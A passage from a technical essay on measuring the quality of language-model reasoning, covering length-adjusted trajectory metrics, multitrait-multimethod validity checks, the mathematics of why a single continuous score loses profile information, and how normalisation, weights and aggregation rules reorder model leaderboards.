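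Adjusting for length also matters for effective dimension. Masoomi and colleagues found that harder problems had trajectories with more dimensions. Gjølbye and colleagues, who counted the directions that capture 90% of the spread, found the same before adjusting for length. After the adjustment, the correlation with difficulty in reasoning models fell from +0.65 to +0.18 in programming and from +0.58 to 0.00 in satisfiability, so much of what looked like a separate property was length.

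Raw directness therefore adds little to a profile that already includes the number of tokens. The same could be true of the displacement per token that Jiang and colleagues use to predict correctness, since it falls as traces get longer. If incorrect traces are also longer, part of the prediction comes from length. However, adjusting for length can also remove some of the effect of difficulty, because a hard problem may need more thought.

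The researchers point out that what remains after the adjustment isn't a measure of quality either. In programming, the link between difficulty and directness went along with changes of strategy and expressions of doubt in the text, most clearly in the four models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a direct path were a sign of confident reasoning.

### One property measured in two ways

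Psychologists check for this kind of problem with the multitrait-multimethod test, in which they measure at least two properties, each by at least two methods. Two measurements of one property by different methods should agree more than measurements of different properties by the same method. If they don't, the scores depend more on the method than on the property.

In this invented example, human graders and a judge model (a language model that grades text) both rate a set of traces for coherence and relevance:

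| | Coherence, human | Relevance, human | Coherence, judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, human | 0.35 | | |
| Coherence, judge model | 0.70 | 0.20 | |
| Relevance, judge model | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Humans and the judge model agree on coherence at 0.70 and on relevance at 0.65. The correlation between coherence and relevance is lower, at 0.35 when humans rate both and 0.40 when the judge model does, so the two properties pass the test for measuring different things. If the correlation between properties had been higher than the agreement between graders, the most likely explanation would be that each grader forms a general impression of a trace and uses it to score both properties.

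Corrected directness does poorly on the first half of this test. Its relation to difficulty should be about the same under any sensible adjustment for length, but two of the three alternative adjustments gave results that didn't match the main one's. Curvature has a similar problem even before any adjustment, because two formulas for it can rank the same two paths in opposite orders.

Sakhawat and colleagues propose organising language model evaluation around the multitrait-multimethod test. They sort nine metrics into a grid. Five measure instability under changes in wording, persona, language, conversation length or reasoning style. Two measure the model's position, one measures how well it covers opposing views, and one measures the stability of the judge. The researchers describe the three underlying dimensions (instability, position and coverage) as orthogonal, meaning that knowing a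 model's value on one should not help predict its value on another.

The paper gives no measured correlations between the nine metrics, so the grid is only a plan for a test. The grid also can't yet support the full test, because coverage has only one metric, which leaves nothing to compare it with. The researchers place one metric, the width of a model's range of outputs, under position in one version of the grid and under expressiveness in another.

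Some of the metrics also depend on each other by definition. The language score, which measures differences between languages, is the average distance between a model's answers in different languages divided by its instability under paraphrase. If two models both have an average distance of 0.5, one with a paraphrase instability of 0.5 scores 1 and one with an instability of 0.1 scores 5. Low paraphrase instability therefore tends to produce a high language score through the division alone, although the researchers suggest that this combination points to a specific weakness across languages.

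They cite only one correlation between two of their dimensions, a figure of −0.41 from earlier work between political slant and the coverage of opposing views. If anything, this is evidence against orthogonality. They say that dimensions can be structurally orthogonal but correlated in a particular population, but then it's hard to see what result could count against the claim that the dimensions are orthogonal.

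### Six dimensions before and after a correction

A study that did measure its correlations is more informative, partly because its results changed. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, tested seven models on 975 items from four datasets: school mathematics, academic subjects, common-sense questions and a synthetic set of their own. They scored six dimensions from 0 to 1:

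- Correctness is the share of right answers.
- Consistency is how often three attempts at a question give the same answer.
- Robustness is accuracy on reworded versions of questions the model first got right.
- Coherence is the share of neighbouring sentences that a small language model doesn't flag as contradictory.
- Efficiency combines correctness with brevity.
- Stability is how similar the three traces are in meaning.

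In its abstract, the first version of *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* called 11 of the 15 pairs of properties independent because their correlations were weaker than 0.50. It also described coherence as orthogonal to correctness, and reported that DeepSeek-V3 ranked second under weights that favour accuracy but fifth under weights meant for legal work.

Şenol and colleagues later found two errors in their scoring. The program that marked short answers could match them inside unrelated text, such as "D" in "drastic" or "5" in "25". The consistency score required two responses to have identical text, so a model that phrased the same right answer in two ways counted as inconsistent. They corrected both errors and reran the models with some changes to the settings.

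| Result | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a correlation weaker than 0.50 | 11 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Coherence against correctness | −0.172 | −0.083 |
| Consistency against correctness, across the seven models | −0.46 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3's rank with accuracy weights | 2nd | 2nd |
| DeepSeek-V3's rank with legal weights | 5th | 2nd |

The consistency row and the revised legal rank are derived from the scores the paper lists for each model. The paper's own revised figure for consistency against correctness is 0.928, calculated from 28 points, one for each combination of model and dataset. On either calculation, consistency looked like a separate property before the revision and nearly repeated correctness after it. Most of that change probably came from the new scoring, although the other changes may have contributed.

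The reversal in DeepSeek-V3's rank depended on small score differences even before the correction. With the accuracy weights it was ahead of third place by 0.004, and with the legal weights only 0.018 separated second place from fifth. In the revised scores, the five dimensions other than correctness barely change the ranking of these seven models. Six of the paper's seven sets of weights give the same order as correctness alone, and the seventh, a set for small devices that gives half the weight to efficiency, only swaps two pairs of adjacent models.

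Some of this overlap is built into the definitions. A wrong answer gets an efficiency of 0 however short it is, so a model's efficiency can't exceed its correctness. Robustness counts only questions the model first answered correctly, which also links it to correctness.

Only coherence still looks like a separate dimension. Its revised correlation with correctness, −0.083, isn't statistically significant, so a value this far from zero could easily arise by chance if there were no relation. But with 28 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.44 to +0.30, so the data are also compatible with a moderate negative correlation. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 28 points as unrelated although four come from each model.

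The correlation also depends on the unit of analysis. Across the seven models, averaged over datasets, the correlation between coherence and correctness is −0.51, so the more accurate models tended to be less coherent. With only seven points, the interval is very wide, from about −0.91 to +0.39. The correlation across the 28 points mixes differences between models with differences between datasets, which can have opposite effects on it. Neither correlation is based on individual traces, so neither can establish whether a coherent trace is more likely to be correct.

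A cut-off of 0.50 is also a lenient standard for independence. With 28 points, any correlation stronger than about 0.37 is statistically significant, so a pair at 0.45 would count as independent despite clear evidence of a relation. Even a correlation of zero would rule out only a straight-line relation. If the best traces have moderate curvature and very smooth or very jagged ones tend to fail, curvature could predict correctness well and still have no correlation with it.

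A simpler explanation for why coherence stands apart is that the measure may be weak. It checks only neighbouring sentences for contradictions, and a one-sentence response automatically gets 1. Phi-2, the least accurate model at 0.426, has the highest coherence at 0.860. Şenol and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores of this kind correlated with human judgements at no more than 0.453. By contrast, correctness and consistency, which share a method for extracting answers, correlate at 0.928. The multitrait-multimethod test is meant to catch this pattern. The figures come from different studies and can't settle the matter, but they don't establish coherence as a separate property.

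### Right answers without their prerequisites

Researchers can also look for a property in the pattern of right and wrong answers across related questions. Cui, Do and Sachan (2026), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, started from a theory of learning in which nobody can master a topic without first mastering its prerequisites. They used the New York State mathematics curriculum to work out which of 4,118 questions are prerequisites for which others. For every question a model answered correctly, they checked how many of that question's prerequisites the model had also answered correctly. They tested eight models and compared the results with the records of about 18,000 students.

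| | Accuracy | Prerequisites also correct | Correct answers with every prerequisite correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 79.6% | 93.6% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71.6% | 79.0% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.1% | 82.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84.9% | 86.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-80B | 92.5% | 93.9% | 48.2% |

The measure in the middle column adds almost nothing to accuracy when comparing models, because it puts all eight in the same order apart from one tie. This is expected, since it is itself the accuracy on a selected set of questions. The order under the strict measure in the last column differs a little more, because Qwen2.5-32B is more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B but has slightly fewer correct answers with a full set of prerequisites.

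Cui and colleagues also had a judge model rate the traces of five models for relevance, coherence and accuracy. The three strongest received similar ratings (for relevance, 4.76, 4.86 and 4.93), while their rates on the strict measure were 20.8%, 27.3% and 25.4%. Cui and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of score are complementary. That may be right, but three models are limited evidence, and the last two differ by less than two percentage points on the strict measure.

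The difference between models and students is much larger, though the comparison isn't quite even. Each student attempted only some of the questions, so a student's correct answer probably had fewer prerequisites to check, which makes a perfect record easier. The links between questions also contain errors, because a language model assigned the topics. In a hand check of 400 questions, 79.3% were right. On those verified questions the gap remained, with 81.6% for students and 55.7% for the best model.

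The researchers looked for the same property by a second method. If models build on prerequisites as learners do, worked examples of the prerequisites should help them more than other examples. Instead, examples on the same topic did better, while prerequisite examples raised the accuracy of Qwen3-80B by 0.5 percentage points and lowered that of Qwen2.5-7B by 0.56. The two methods seem to agree, but the second result could also occur in a model whose knowledge is well ordered, because a model that already knows the prerequisites has little to gain from seeing them.

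Their last comparison, which doesn't depend on the curriculum, measured how far a weaker model's correct answers fall within a stronger model's. On their scale, 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means that the stronger model solves everything the weaker one does. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have almost the same accuracy, 85.0% and 84.0%, but their overlap is only 0.38. Some of the mismatch may be luck, since a model can answer the same question differently on another attempt, but each model can solve many of the questions the other gets wrong.

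## What is lost mathematically when a profile becomes one number

Suppose two properties are in fact distinct, and we can measure both without error. A formula that turns them into one number will still lose some information. We can work out fairly exactly what is lost and when it matters.

### Why some profiles must share a score

A score is continuous if small enough changes in the profile produce only small changes in the score. Means, minima and most other common formulas are continuous. If a profile has two properties that each run from 0 to 1, and every pair of values is possible, then the profiles fill a square. No continuous score can give every profile in that square its own value. We prove this by contradiction, assuming that such a score exists.

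1. The square is connected, which means that it is all in one piece. A continuous score can't break it into separate pieces, so the scores also form one piece. On a number line, that is an interval.
2. Pick any three profiles. Their scores all differ, so one score lies between the other two. Call the profile with the middle score P.
3. Remove P from the square. The rest is still connected, because any path that went through P can go round it.
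4. The scores of the remaining profiles should therefore still form an interval. But P was the only profile with its score, so there is now a gap with scores on both sides of it. This is the contradiction.

We can also show why different profiles share a score. If two profiles score 0.3 and 0.7, we can draw two routes between them that meet only at the ends. The score must pass through 0.5 on each route, so at least two profiles score 0.5. With three or more properties, we can hold all but two fixed and use the same argument.

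*On the Cantor set and the Cantor-Lebesgue functions* (2021) credits Eugen Netto with showing an early version of this result in 1879, that a one-to-one correspondence between an interval and a square can't be continuous. *The Brouwer invariance theorems in reverse mathematics* (2020) states the general form, that no continuous map from a space into one with fewer dimensions keeps all the points distinct. Two continuous scores therefore can't keep all combinations of three independent properties distinct either.

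Profiles that share a score can also be very different. *Metaphors in systolic geometry* (Guth, 2010) explains the "large fiber lemma", by which any continuous map from a cube with sides of length 1 to a space with fewer dimensions must give the same value to at least two points that are 1 or more apart. In our square, a distance of 1 is the whole range of a property. A score that ignored invariance would meet this minimum exactly, because a model with an invariance of 0 could tie with a model with an invariance of 1. The mean has a wider tie, between (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are 1.41 apart. However, the lemma assumes that profiles fill the whole cube. If no real model comes near those corners, the widest ties never occur.

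### Which questions a score can answer

A level set contains all the profiles that receive the same score. If the score is the mean of invariance and displacement, the level set for 0.7 is a straight line from invariance 0.4 and displacement 1.0 to invariance 1.0 and displacement 0.4.

A reader can answer a question about a profile from its score alone if and only if the answer is constant on each level set, meaning each set of profiles that share a score. If two profiles in a level set have different answers, the reader sees the same number for both and must get at least one wrong.

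For example, suppose someone wants to know whether a model's invariance is at least 0.6. A mean of 0.8 or more guarantees it, because displacement can contribute at most 1 to the sum. A mean below 0.3 rules it out. If the mean is between those values, invariance could be above or below 0.6.

Two models evaluated by Şenol and colleagues nearly share a level set. On a balanced composite of six dimensions, DeepSeek-V3 scores 0.766 and Gemini-2.5-Flash scores 0.756. DeepSeek's scores range from 0.540 for efficiency to 0.927 for robustness, while Gemini's are more even. Gemini also scores higher than DeepSeek on coherence, at 0.782, which a reader could not tell from the composites alone.

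### Scores that lose nothing

The proof depends on continuity, and without it a single number can hold a whole profile. *Was Cantor Surprised?* (Gouvêa, 2011) describes a method that Georg Cantor sent to Richard Dedekind in June 1877, which combines two numbers by alternating their decimal digits. With four digits for each property, the profile (0.4999, 0) becomes 0.40909090 and (0.5000, 0) becomes 0.50000000. Separating the alternating digits recovers both properties.

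Dedekind replied two days later that some numbers, such as 0.120101010101…, didn't correspond to any pair under Cantor's rules. Cantor needed a perfect correspondence between the square and the interval, so he had to find another proof. *Building Cantor's Bijection* (Nicolay and Simons, 2014) completes the digit method with a later theorem. The gap Dedekind found doesn't matter for a score, which can leave a few values unused.

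The main problem is that the score is unstable, so a small measurement error could change it a great deal. The two profiles above differ by 0.0001 on one property, but their scores differ by about 0.09. Cantor wrote 0.5 as 0.4999…, which moves this jump to just above 0.5 but doesn't remove it. Very different profiles can also have almost the same score. The profile (0.4999, 0.9999) becomes 0.49999999 and (0.5000, 0) becomes 0.50000000, although their second properties differ by almost 1. The eight-digit score is two four-digit numbers written as one, so rounding it to two decimal places would leave only the first digit of each property.

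Interleaving still preserves dominance. If one profile dominates another, its interleaved score has the larger digit at the first place where the two scores differ, so its score is larger. A score can therefore keep the whole profile and preserve dominance, but it can't also be continuous.

When the list of models is finite, almost any weighted sum gives different scores to different profiles. In the earlier example, model A had 0.80 for invariance and 0.60 for displacement, and model C had 0.55 and 0.90. They tie only if the weights are in the ratio 6 to 5. Each pair of profiles has at most one such ratio, so the 6,216 pairs among 112 models rule out at most 6,216 of infinitely many ratios. Someone who already has the list of profiles could then use a score to look up the right one. A reader without the list can't tell from the equal-weight scores, 0.70 for A and 0.725 for C, that C has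 the lower invariance. Rounding can also create ties, and a new model can get the same score as an existing one.

### The order that a score adds

A score also ranks pairs such as A and C, which dominance leaves unordered, and the number of such pairs grows quickly with the number of properties. Suppose that the properties are unrelated and that exact ties never happen. For two models picked at random, the chance that one of them dominates the other is

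$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k = \frac{1}{2^{k-1}}$$

where $k$ is the number of properties. This is one half for two properties, a quarter for three and 1 in 64 for seven. In the last case, the aggregation rule decides the order of 63 pairs out of every 64. Properties that rise and fall together leave fewer pairs unordered, so the rule has less to decide when a profile contains a lot of overlap.

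Giving two different profiles the same score also involves a choice. If the score rises with every property, neither profile can dominate the other, so treating them as equal sets an exchange rate between properties. With the plain mean, a gain of 0.1 in displacement exactly offsets a loss of 0.1 in invariance. That rate may be sensible for some purpose, but it comes from the rule for combining the properties rather than from the measurements, and different rules set different rates.

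### When one number is enough for a decision

A single score can still be enough for one yes-or-no outcome, because the probability of that outcome given the profile keeps all the profile's information about it. The TRACED probability, discussed earlier, illustrates this.

Let $Y$ be 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let the score be

$$s(x) = P(Y=1 \mid \text{profile} = x)$$

All profiles with the same value of $s$ have the same chance of the outcome, so once we know a trace's value of $s$, learning its exact profile doesn't change that chance.

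Suppose that accepting a correct answer gains 1 and accepting a wrong one loses 4. If the score $s$ is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected gain from accepting is $s - 4(1-s)$, which is positive when $s$ is above 0.8. Accepting is therefore the right decision for any two traces that score 0.85, however much their curvatures differ. Many profiles still share a value of $s$, as the continuity proof shows, but their differences don't affect this decision.

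Guo (2026) argues against single scores in *The Deterministic Horizon*. Guo still allows that a rule such as accepting a system if it scores above 0.8 can be valid, although a score of 0.7 wouldn't tell an engineer what to fix.

The guarantee holds only for the true probability. An estimate from a badly chosen formula can lose useful information, and even a good estimate can become wrong on a different kind of problem. Someone who kept the profiles could then fit a new formula to them. How well real scores predict correctness is a separate, empirical question.

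Two outcomes generally need two numbers. One trace might have a 90% chance of being correct and a 90% chance of surviving a rewording of the problem, while another has chances of 90% and 30%. The chance of being correct doesn't distinguish them. If the two chances can vary independently over even a small range, the possible pairs fill a patch of the plane, and no continuous score gives every point in such a patch its own value.

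One number is enough if the chance of one outcome determines the chance of the other, for instance if the second is always the square of the first. But two numbers can be too few for questions about both outcomes together. If each has a 90% chance, the chance that both happen could be anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on how often they fail on the same traces.

### A theorem about multi-stage pipelines

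Guo's thesis, submitted to the University of Hong Kong in May 2026, applies the same mathematics to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, and a language model writes an answer from them. If the answer is wrong, an engineer wants to know which stage failed.

Guo gives each of $k$ stages a quality between 0 and 1 and considers any continuous score that depends on those qualities. The score is "diagnostically complete" if it gives every combination of qualities its own value. The theorem has three parts for systems with two or more stages:

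- No continuous score is diagnostically complete.
- If the score never falls when a stage improves, its level sets have at least $k-1$ dimensions. With five stages and qualities measured to the nearest 0.1, the number of combinations behind one score is on the order of 10,000.
- A complete diagnosis needs at least $k$ independent metrics, and $k$ are enough.

The first part is correct and follows from the connectedness proof. The second fails at the ends of the scale, because the mean is 1 only if every stage is perfect. Guo's proof excludes these end points, but the theorem as stated includes them. Between the end points, the result holds even for scores that sometimes fall when a stage improves. The level set has to separate the lower-scoring combinations from the higher-scoring ones, and a set that separates a $k$-dimensional cube must have at least $k-1$ dimensions.

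The claim that $k$ metrics are enough is only guaranteed to hold among nearby combinations of qualities. Guo shows that metrics can be independent in this local sense and still give identical readings for distant combinations. In an invented example, the first stage's quality sets a point's distance from a centre, from 1 to 2, and the second stage's quality sets its angle, which makes two full turns as the quality rises from 0 to 1. The two metrics are the point's horizontal and vertical positions. They distinguish nearby combinations everywhere, but second-stage qualities of 0.1 and 0.6 give identical readings when the first-stage quality is the same. Using one good metric for each stage avoids this problem.

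Guo also tested the idea on 500 questions by worsening either retrieval or generation. An automatic faithfulness score, which is supposed to measure whether the answer follows from the documents, fell from 0.88 to 0.71 with worse retrieval and to 0.74 with a weaker language model, so it was hard to tell the two faults apart from this score. A score for the relevance of the documents fell from 0.92 to 0.59 with worse retrieval, but only to 0.89 with the weaker model. We'd expect this from the rule about level sets, since a single score can diagnose one stage if the others barely affect it.

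In a second experiment, 32 practitioners tried to find two faults in a system. Nine of the 11 who had a metric for each stage found both, compared with three of the 11 who had the usual scores and four of the 10 who had neither. Guo reports a p-value of 0.012 for the difference between stage metrics and the usual scores, below the 0.017 required after allowing for three comparisons. Recalculating the usual two-sided Fisher's exact test from these counts gives about 0.03, which is above that threshold. In another study, 24 practitioners saw the usual scores in the first phase and the stage metrics in the second. The share who found both faults rose from 12.5% to 87.5%, but practice may have helped.

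The basic impossibility carries over to reasoning profiles, because the proof doesn't depend on what the numbers measure. The number of metrics needed may be smaller, though, because Guo assumes that the stage qualities fill the whole cube, while properties of a trajectory can constrain each other. For example, any two of displacement, total distance and directness usually determine the third, so two numbers are enough. If all the properties depended on one underlying quantity, a single score could recover the whole profile.

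The practical argument is also weaker for reasoning. An engineer can replace a faulty search program and leave the language model alone. But no separate part of a model produces curvature, so an engineer can't replace a part to change curvature without also affecting displacement. A full profile might still help someone investigate a failure, but unlike stage metrics, it wouldn't show what to repair.

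### Three demands on one score

Kompaneets's theorem about texts goes further than Guo's, since it allows a score at most one of three desirable qualities.

An embedding model turns each sentence of a text into a vector, and nearly identical vectors are merged. Novelty measures how far the average vector lies from that of 40 neutral sentences. Breadth combines the vectors' average angular distance from the centre with the effective number of directions in which they spread. Integration is the average similarity between each vector and its second-nearest neighbour. Dickinson's poetry has a breadth of 0.3 and an integration of 0.58, while short dialogues have 2.7 and 0.24.

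Kompaneets puts each property on a common scale and combines them as

$$S = \left(\tilde N^{0.5}\,\tilde B^{3}\,\tilde I\right)^{1/4.5}$$

where the marks above the letters mean that the values have been rescaled. The stabler score uses min-max scaling, in which the lowest value in a reference set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The ranking score uses each value's rank in the reference set. If four texts have breadths of 0, 1, 2 and 20, min-max scaling gives 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 1, so one outlier squeezes the others together. Ranks give 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1, which keeps them apart, but a tiny change can move a text past its neighbour and make its value jump.

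The three demands are:

- **Stability.** A paraphrase changes the score by no more than a chosen percentage, and the score of two joined texts is close to a value computed from their separate scores.
- **Reliable ordering.** The score passes enough of 28 checks on which of two texts should rank higher, even after random resampling of the sentences.
- **Comparability.** If two embedding models represent texts similarly, the score ranks texts similarly under both, with the same reference set.

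Under paraphrase of the merge-sort passage, the min-max score drifted by about 6% and the ranking score by 21%. The ranking score had 25 passes and the min-max score had 21. These results fit the claimed trade-off, but the theorem covers every score of this general form, not just these two.

As stated, the theorem fails if even one score can meet the second or third demand. If such a score runs from 0 to 1, we can multiply it by 0.01 and add 1. Every text then scores between 1 and 1.01, so no paraphrase can change the score by more than 1%. We can also predict the score of two joined texts as 1.005 and never be wrong by more than 0.005. A smaller multiplier works for a tighter tolerance. The texts stay in the same order, so the new score still meets the demand that the old one met, and it also meets the demand for stability. Kompaneets could prevent this by measuring drift against the spread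 of scores across texts, but the theorem would then need a new proof.

The existing proof has other gaps. It treats min-max scaling as the only smooth choice, although a smooth curve centred on the median could limit the effect of outliers without making the score jump. It also uses the 21 passes to argue that smooth scores can't order texts reliably, but those passes are evidence about only one score on one benchmark. For comparability, Kompaneets correctly argues that similar rankings under two embedding models don't guarantee stability or reliable ordering, but this doesn't show that comparability is incompatible with either.

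The two recommended scores don't clearly illustrate the theorem either. The limit on paraphrase drift can be set anywhere below 50%, and at 30% both scores pass on the merge-sort example. The ranking score is supposed to meet the requirement for reliable ordering, but it can't do so at any single tolerance $\delta$. The average pass rate under resampling must exceed $0.5+\delta$, and it is 0.64, so $\delta$ must be below 0.14. At least a share $1-\delta$ of the checks must also remain significant after correction for multiple tests, and only 21 of the 28 do, so $\delta$ must be at least 0.25.

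There are reasons to be cautious about the benchmark besides the fall from 25 to 21. Kompaneets chose the weights and the measure of integration by trying 720 configurations on the same 28 checks, and the ranking score uses the configuration that did best. The result therefore probably overstates how well the score performs, and the comparison with the min-max score may be biased. Breadth alone, using ranks, also passes 21. Surviving the correction doesn't require much either, because each check is tested against a pass rate of one half. With 300 resamples, a check that succeeded only 60% of the time would count as significant.

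The drift figures come from a single handmade paraphrase. When Kompaneets resampled sentences within passages, the ranking score drifted by 38% on average, with a 95% interval from 8.5% to 72.1%. This suggests that one pair is a poor guide to stability, although resampling differs from paraphrasing because it can drop or repeat whole sentences.

Kompaneets also compared three embedding models. Their rankings by the separate properties agreed closely, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.98, while their rankings by the scores agreed less, at 0.79 to 0.84. Kompaneets calls this a direct consequence of the theorem, but it could also result from adding properties that are negatively correlated. Suppose that two properties each correlate at 0.95 between embedding models, that their errors are independent, and that the properties correlate with each other at −0.7. Adding them cancels much of the real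 variation but not the errors, so their sum correlates at only 0.83 between models. If the properties correlated at −0.4 instead, their sum would correlate at 0.92, so this cancellation may explain only part of the gap.

For reasoning profiles, this last result is probably more useful than the theorem. It suggests that a composite score can be less reproducible than the properties it combines. Researchers could test this by recomputing both with a different layer or text encoder.

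## How the rule for combining properties changes the ranking

Building a composite score means deciding which direction counts as better for each property, putting the properties on a common scale, weighting them, and combining them with a formula. When no model is best on every property, any of these four steps can change which model ranks first.

### Directions and scales

Higher invariance is better, but if we want lower curvature, we have to reverse the curvature values before combining the two, and there is more than one way to do this. Suppose three models have curvatures of 1, 2 and 4. If we divide 1 by each curvature and rescale the results to run from 0 to 1, the middle model gets 0.33. If we subtract each curvature from 4 and rescale, it gets 0.67. Both methods rank the models' curvatures in the same order, but when we average curvature with another property, the choice of method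 changes the middle model's score by 0.17. Some properties may be best at a middle value. We can score those by their distance from that value, but someone has to choose it.

The next step, normalising, puts properties with different units on a common scale. Javaloy, Vergari and Valera (2025), in *COPA*, show how much this matters with data on 2,148 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They used four methods to choose a model, treating average test score and carbon dioxide emissions as equally important. Positions in the table count from the best model, so 1% is near the top.

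| Method | Chosen model based on | Score | Position on score | Emissions | Position on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw values added together | Qwen2.5-32B | 43.5 | 1% | 3.53 kg | 87% |
| Each value divided by the maximum | GPT-2 | 6.0 | 91% | 0.04 kg | 0.05% |
| Analytic hierarchy process, an older decision method | Falcon3-7B | 34.9 | 7% | 0.62 kg | 21% |
| Javaloy and colleagues' method | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3 | 17% | 0.60 kg | 18% |

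The first two methods in effect ignore one of the two aims. Javaloy and colleagues replace each value with the model's relative rank, so that 0.5 always means the middle of the group, and their method finds a model that ranks about equally well on both aims. But ranks don't record how large a difference is. The Falcon model scores 5.6 points higher with only about 3% more carbon dioxide, and many people would prefer it.

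Min-max scaling, which gives the worst model 0 and the best 1, keeps the relative sizes of the differences, but it makes each model's score depend on which other models are in the group. Suppose model P has 0.9 for directness and 0.5 for invariance, Q has 0.6 and 0.7, and R has 0.5 and 0.4. After scaling, P's mean is 0.67 and Q's is 0.63. Now suppose we add model S, with 0.1 and 0.45. S is worse than P and Q on both properties, but it widens the range for directness, which raises Q's mean to 0.81 and leaves P's at 0.67, so Q now ranks above P. Fixing the ends of each scale in advance prevents this. That is easy for a share of correct answers, which must lie between 0 and 1, but displacement has no natural maximum.

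### Weights

The effect of a weight depends on how the properties are scaled. If invariance runs from 0.90 to 0.92 across a group of models and displacement runs from 0.2 to 0.8, min-max scaling with equal weights makes a difference of 0.02 in invariance count as much as a difference of 0.6 in displacement. Overlap between properties also changes their effective weights. If a profile has three nearly identical measures of accuracy and one of invariance, accuracy makes up three quarters of an equally weighted score.

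This example uses three new models, again called A, B and C, to show how weights and formulas affect a ranking. Smoothness is curvature with the scale reversed so that higher is better, and all three properties are already on a common scale.

| Model | Displacement | Smoothness | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

No model matches or beats another on all three properties. With equal weights, A has the highest mean at 0.717, followed by C at 0.703 and B at 0.693. If we raise the weight on invariance from one third and split the rest equally between the other two properties, A leads until the weight reaches 0.357, C leads from there to 0.556, and B leads above that.

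Some models can't rank first under a weighted mean, even when no other model dominates them. If three models have profiles of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), the third always scores 0.4, and one of the two specialists always scores at least 0.5, whatever the weights. Someone who wants a balanced model would need a different formula.

### What a strength can make up for

For a profile with values $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the arithmetic mean, geometric mean and minimum are:

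$$M = \frac{x_1+\dots+x_n}{n}, \qquad G = (x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n)^{1/n}, \qquad L = \min(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

They put a different model first each time:

| Rule | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.717 | 0.693 | 0.703 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.635 | 0.693 | 0.696 | C |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.60 | B |

Equal gains and losses cancel out in the arithmetic mean, so A's first two values compensate for its poor invariance.

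The geometric mean depends on proportional changes, so doubling one property makes up for halving another. If A's invariance falls by 0.01, its displacement has to rise by about 0.03 to compensate, because A's displacement is about three times its invariance. Even with perfect displacement and smoothness, A would have a geometric mean of only 0.669, still behind B and C. If its invariance rose to 0.40, however, A would rank first.

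With the minimum, no strength can make up for a weakness. A would score 0.30 however good its other values were, because the minimum ignores every value except the lowest. A model with 0.31 on every property would beat A, and one with 0.30 on every property would tie with A, although A dominates that model.

In *Position*, Gilda and Gilda (2026) place the arithmetic mean and the minimum in a larger family of rules called ordered weighted averages. These rules sort a model's values from highest to lowest and weight each value by its place in that order, not by the property it measures. Putting all the weight on the last place gives the minimum, and equal weights give the mean. They summarise each rule by a "pessimism parameter", which is 0 for the maximum, 0.5 for the mean and 1 for the minimum. They want evaluators to state its value, and object most when people quote an average without acknowledging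 that averaging is a choice.

With three or more properties, evaluators would need to publish the full set of weights, not just the pessimism value, because different rules can share the same one. A rule that averages only a model's highest and lowest values also has a pessimism of 0.5, and it ranks C first with 0.725 and A last with 0.625.

Gilda and Gilda recommend using the minimum score when failure on one property undermines the others. For example, a coherent answer can still be false, so coherence shouldn't make up for poor factuality. They don't recommend it for properties that can fail independently, such as performance in English and in Spanish.

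The minimum is the conservative end of the family of averages, as they say, but it can overstate the chance that every step succeeds. If three steps must all succeed and each has an independent 90% chance, the overall chance is 73%, while the minimum is 90%. The product is the right formula here, and it gives the same ranking as the geometric mean. If the values for A, B and C were chances of this kind, C would rank first at 33.7%, just ahead of B at 33.3% and well ahead of A at 25.7%.

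### The mean and the minimum on public leaderboards

Gilda and Gilda compared the two rules on results from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a family of tests from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The larger comparison used *HELM Lite* (2023) and covered 54 models and ten scenarios, including school mathematics, law, medicine and translation. No model was in both the top five by mean and the top five by minimum. The rank correlation over all 54 models was 0.89, but one model moved 21 places between the two rankings.

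The smaller comparison used 22 models and the five tests in Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025). The rank correlation was similar, at 0.87, but four models were in the top five by both mean and minimum. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 5th by mean to 12th by minimum because it scored only 0.28 on Omni-MATH, a test of difficult mathematics.

Two rankings can correlate highly over a whole leaderboard and still disagree completely at the top. Suppose two rankings of 54 models agree on which 20 are best and on the order of the other 34, but their orderings of the best 20 are unrelated. The expected correlation is still about 0.95, and the top fives share no models about one time in five. The lack of overlap in HELM Lite is therefore less surprising than it seems, though the move of 21 places suggests that the disagreement extends beyond the top.

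Noise could explain some of the difference, since it affects a minimum more than a mean. Stanford CRFM uses at most 1,000 questions per scenario, and with 1,000 the share of correct answers has a standard error of up to 0.016. Averaging ten such scenarios reduces the error to about 0.005, because errors in different scenarios partly cancel. If one scenario is clearly a model's worst, the minimum has that scenario's full error.

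Noise also lowers the minimum for models with even profiles. If a model's true score is 0.70 in all ten scenarios, its lowest measured score will be about 0.68 on average. Noise barely lowers the average minimum for a model with one clear weakness, so it puts the balanced models that the minimum should favour at a disadvantage.

Gilda and Gilda don't estimate how much of the reshuffling comes from noise. Errors of this size could easily reorder models with similar scores, but they would move a model 21 places only if a large part of the leaderboard fell within a few hundredths of a point.

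Mismatched units are probably a bigger problem. HELM Lite measures translation with BLEU, which scores a translation by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference translation. A good translation can have a low BLEU score because there are many correct ways to translate a sentence. Gilda and Gilda report a BLEU score of 0.26 as the weakest link, apparently for the best model. If so, translation is the lowest score of any model that scores above 0.26 in the other nine scenarios, and ranking those models by their minimum is the same as ranking them by translation.

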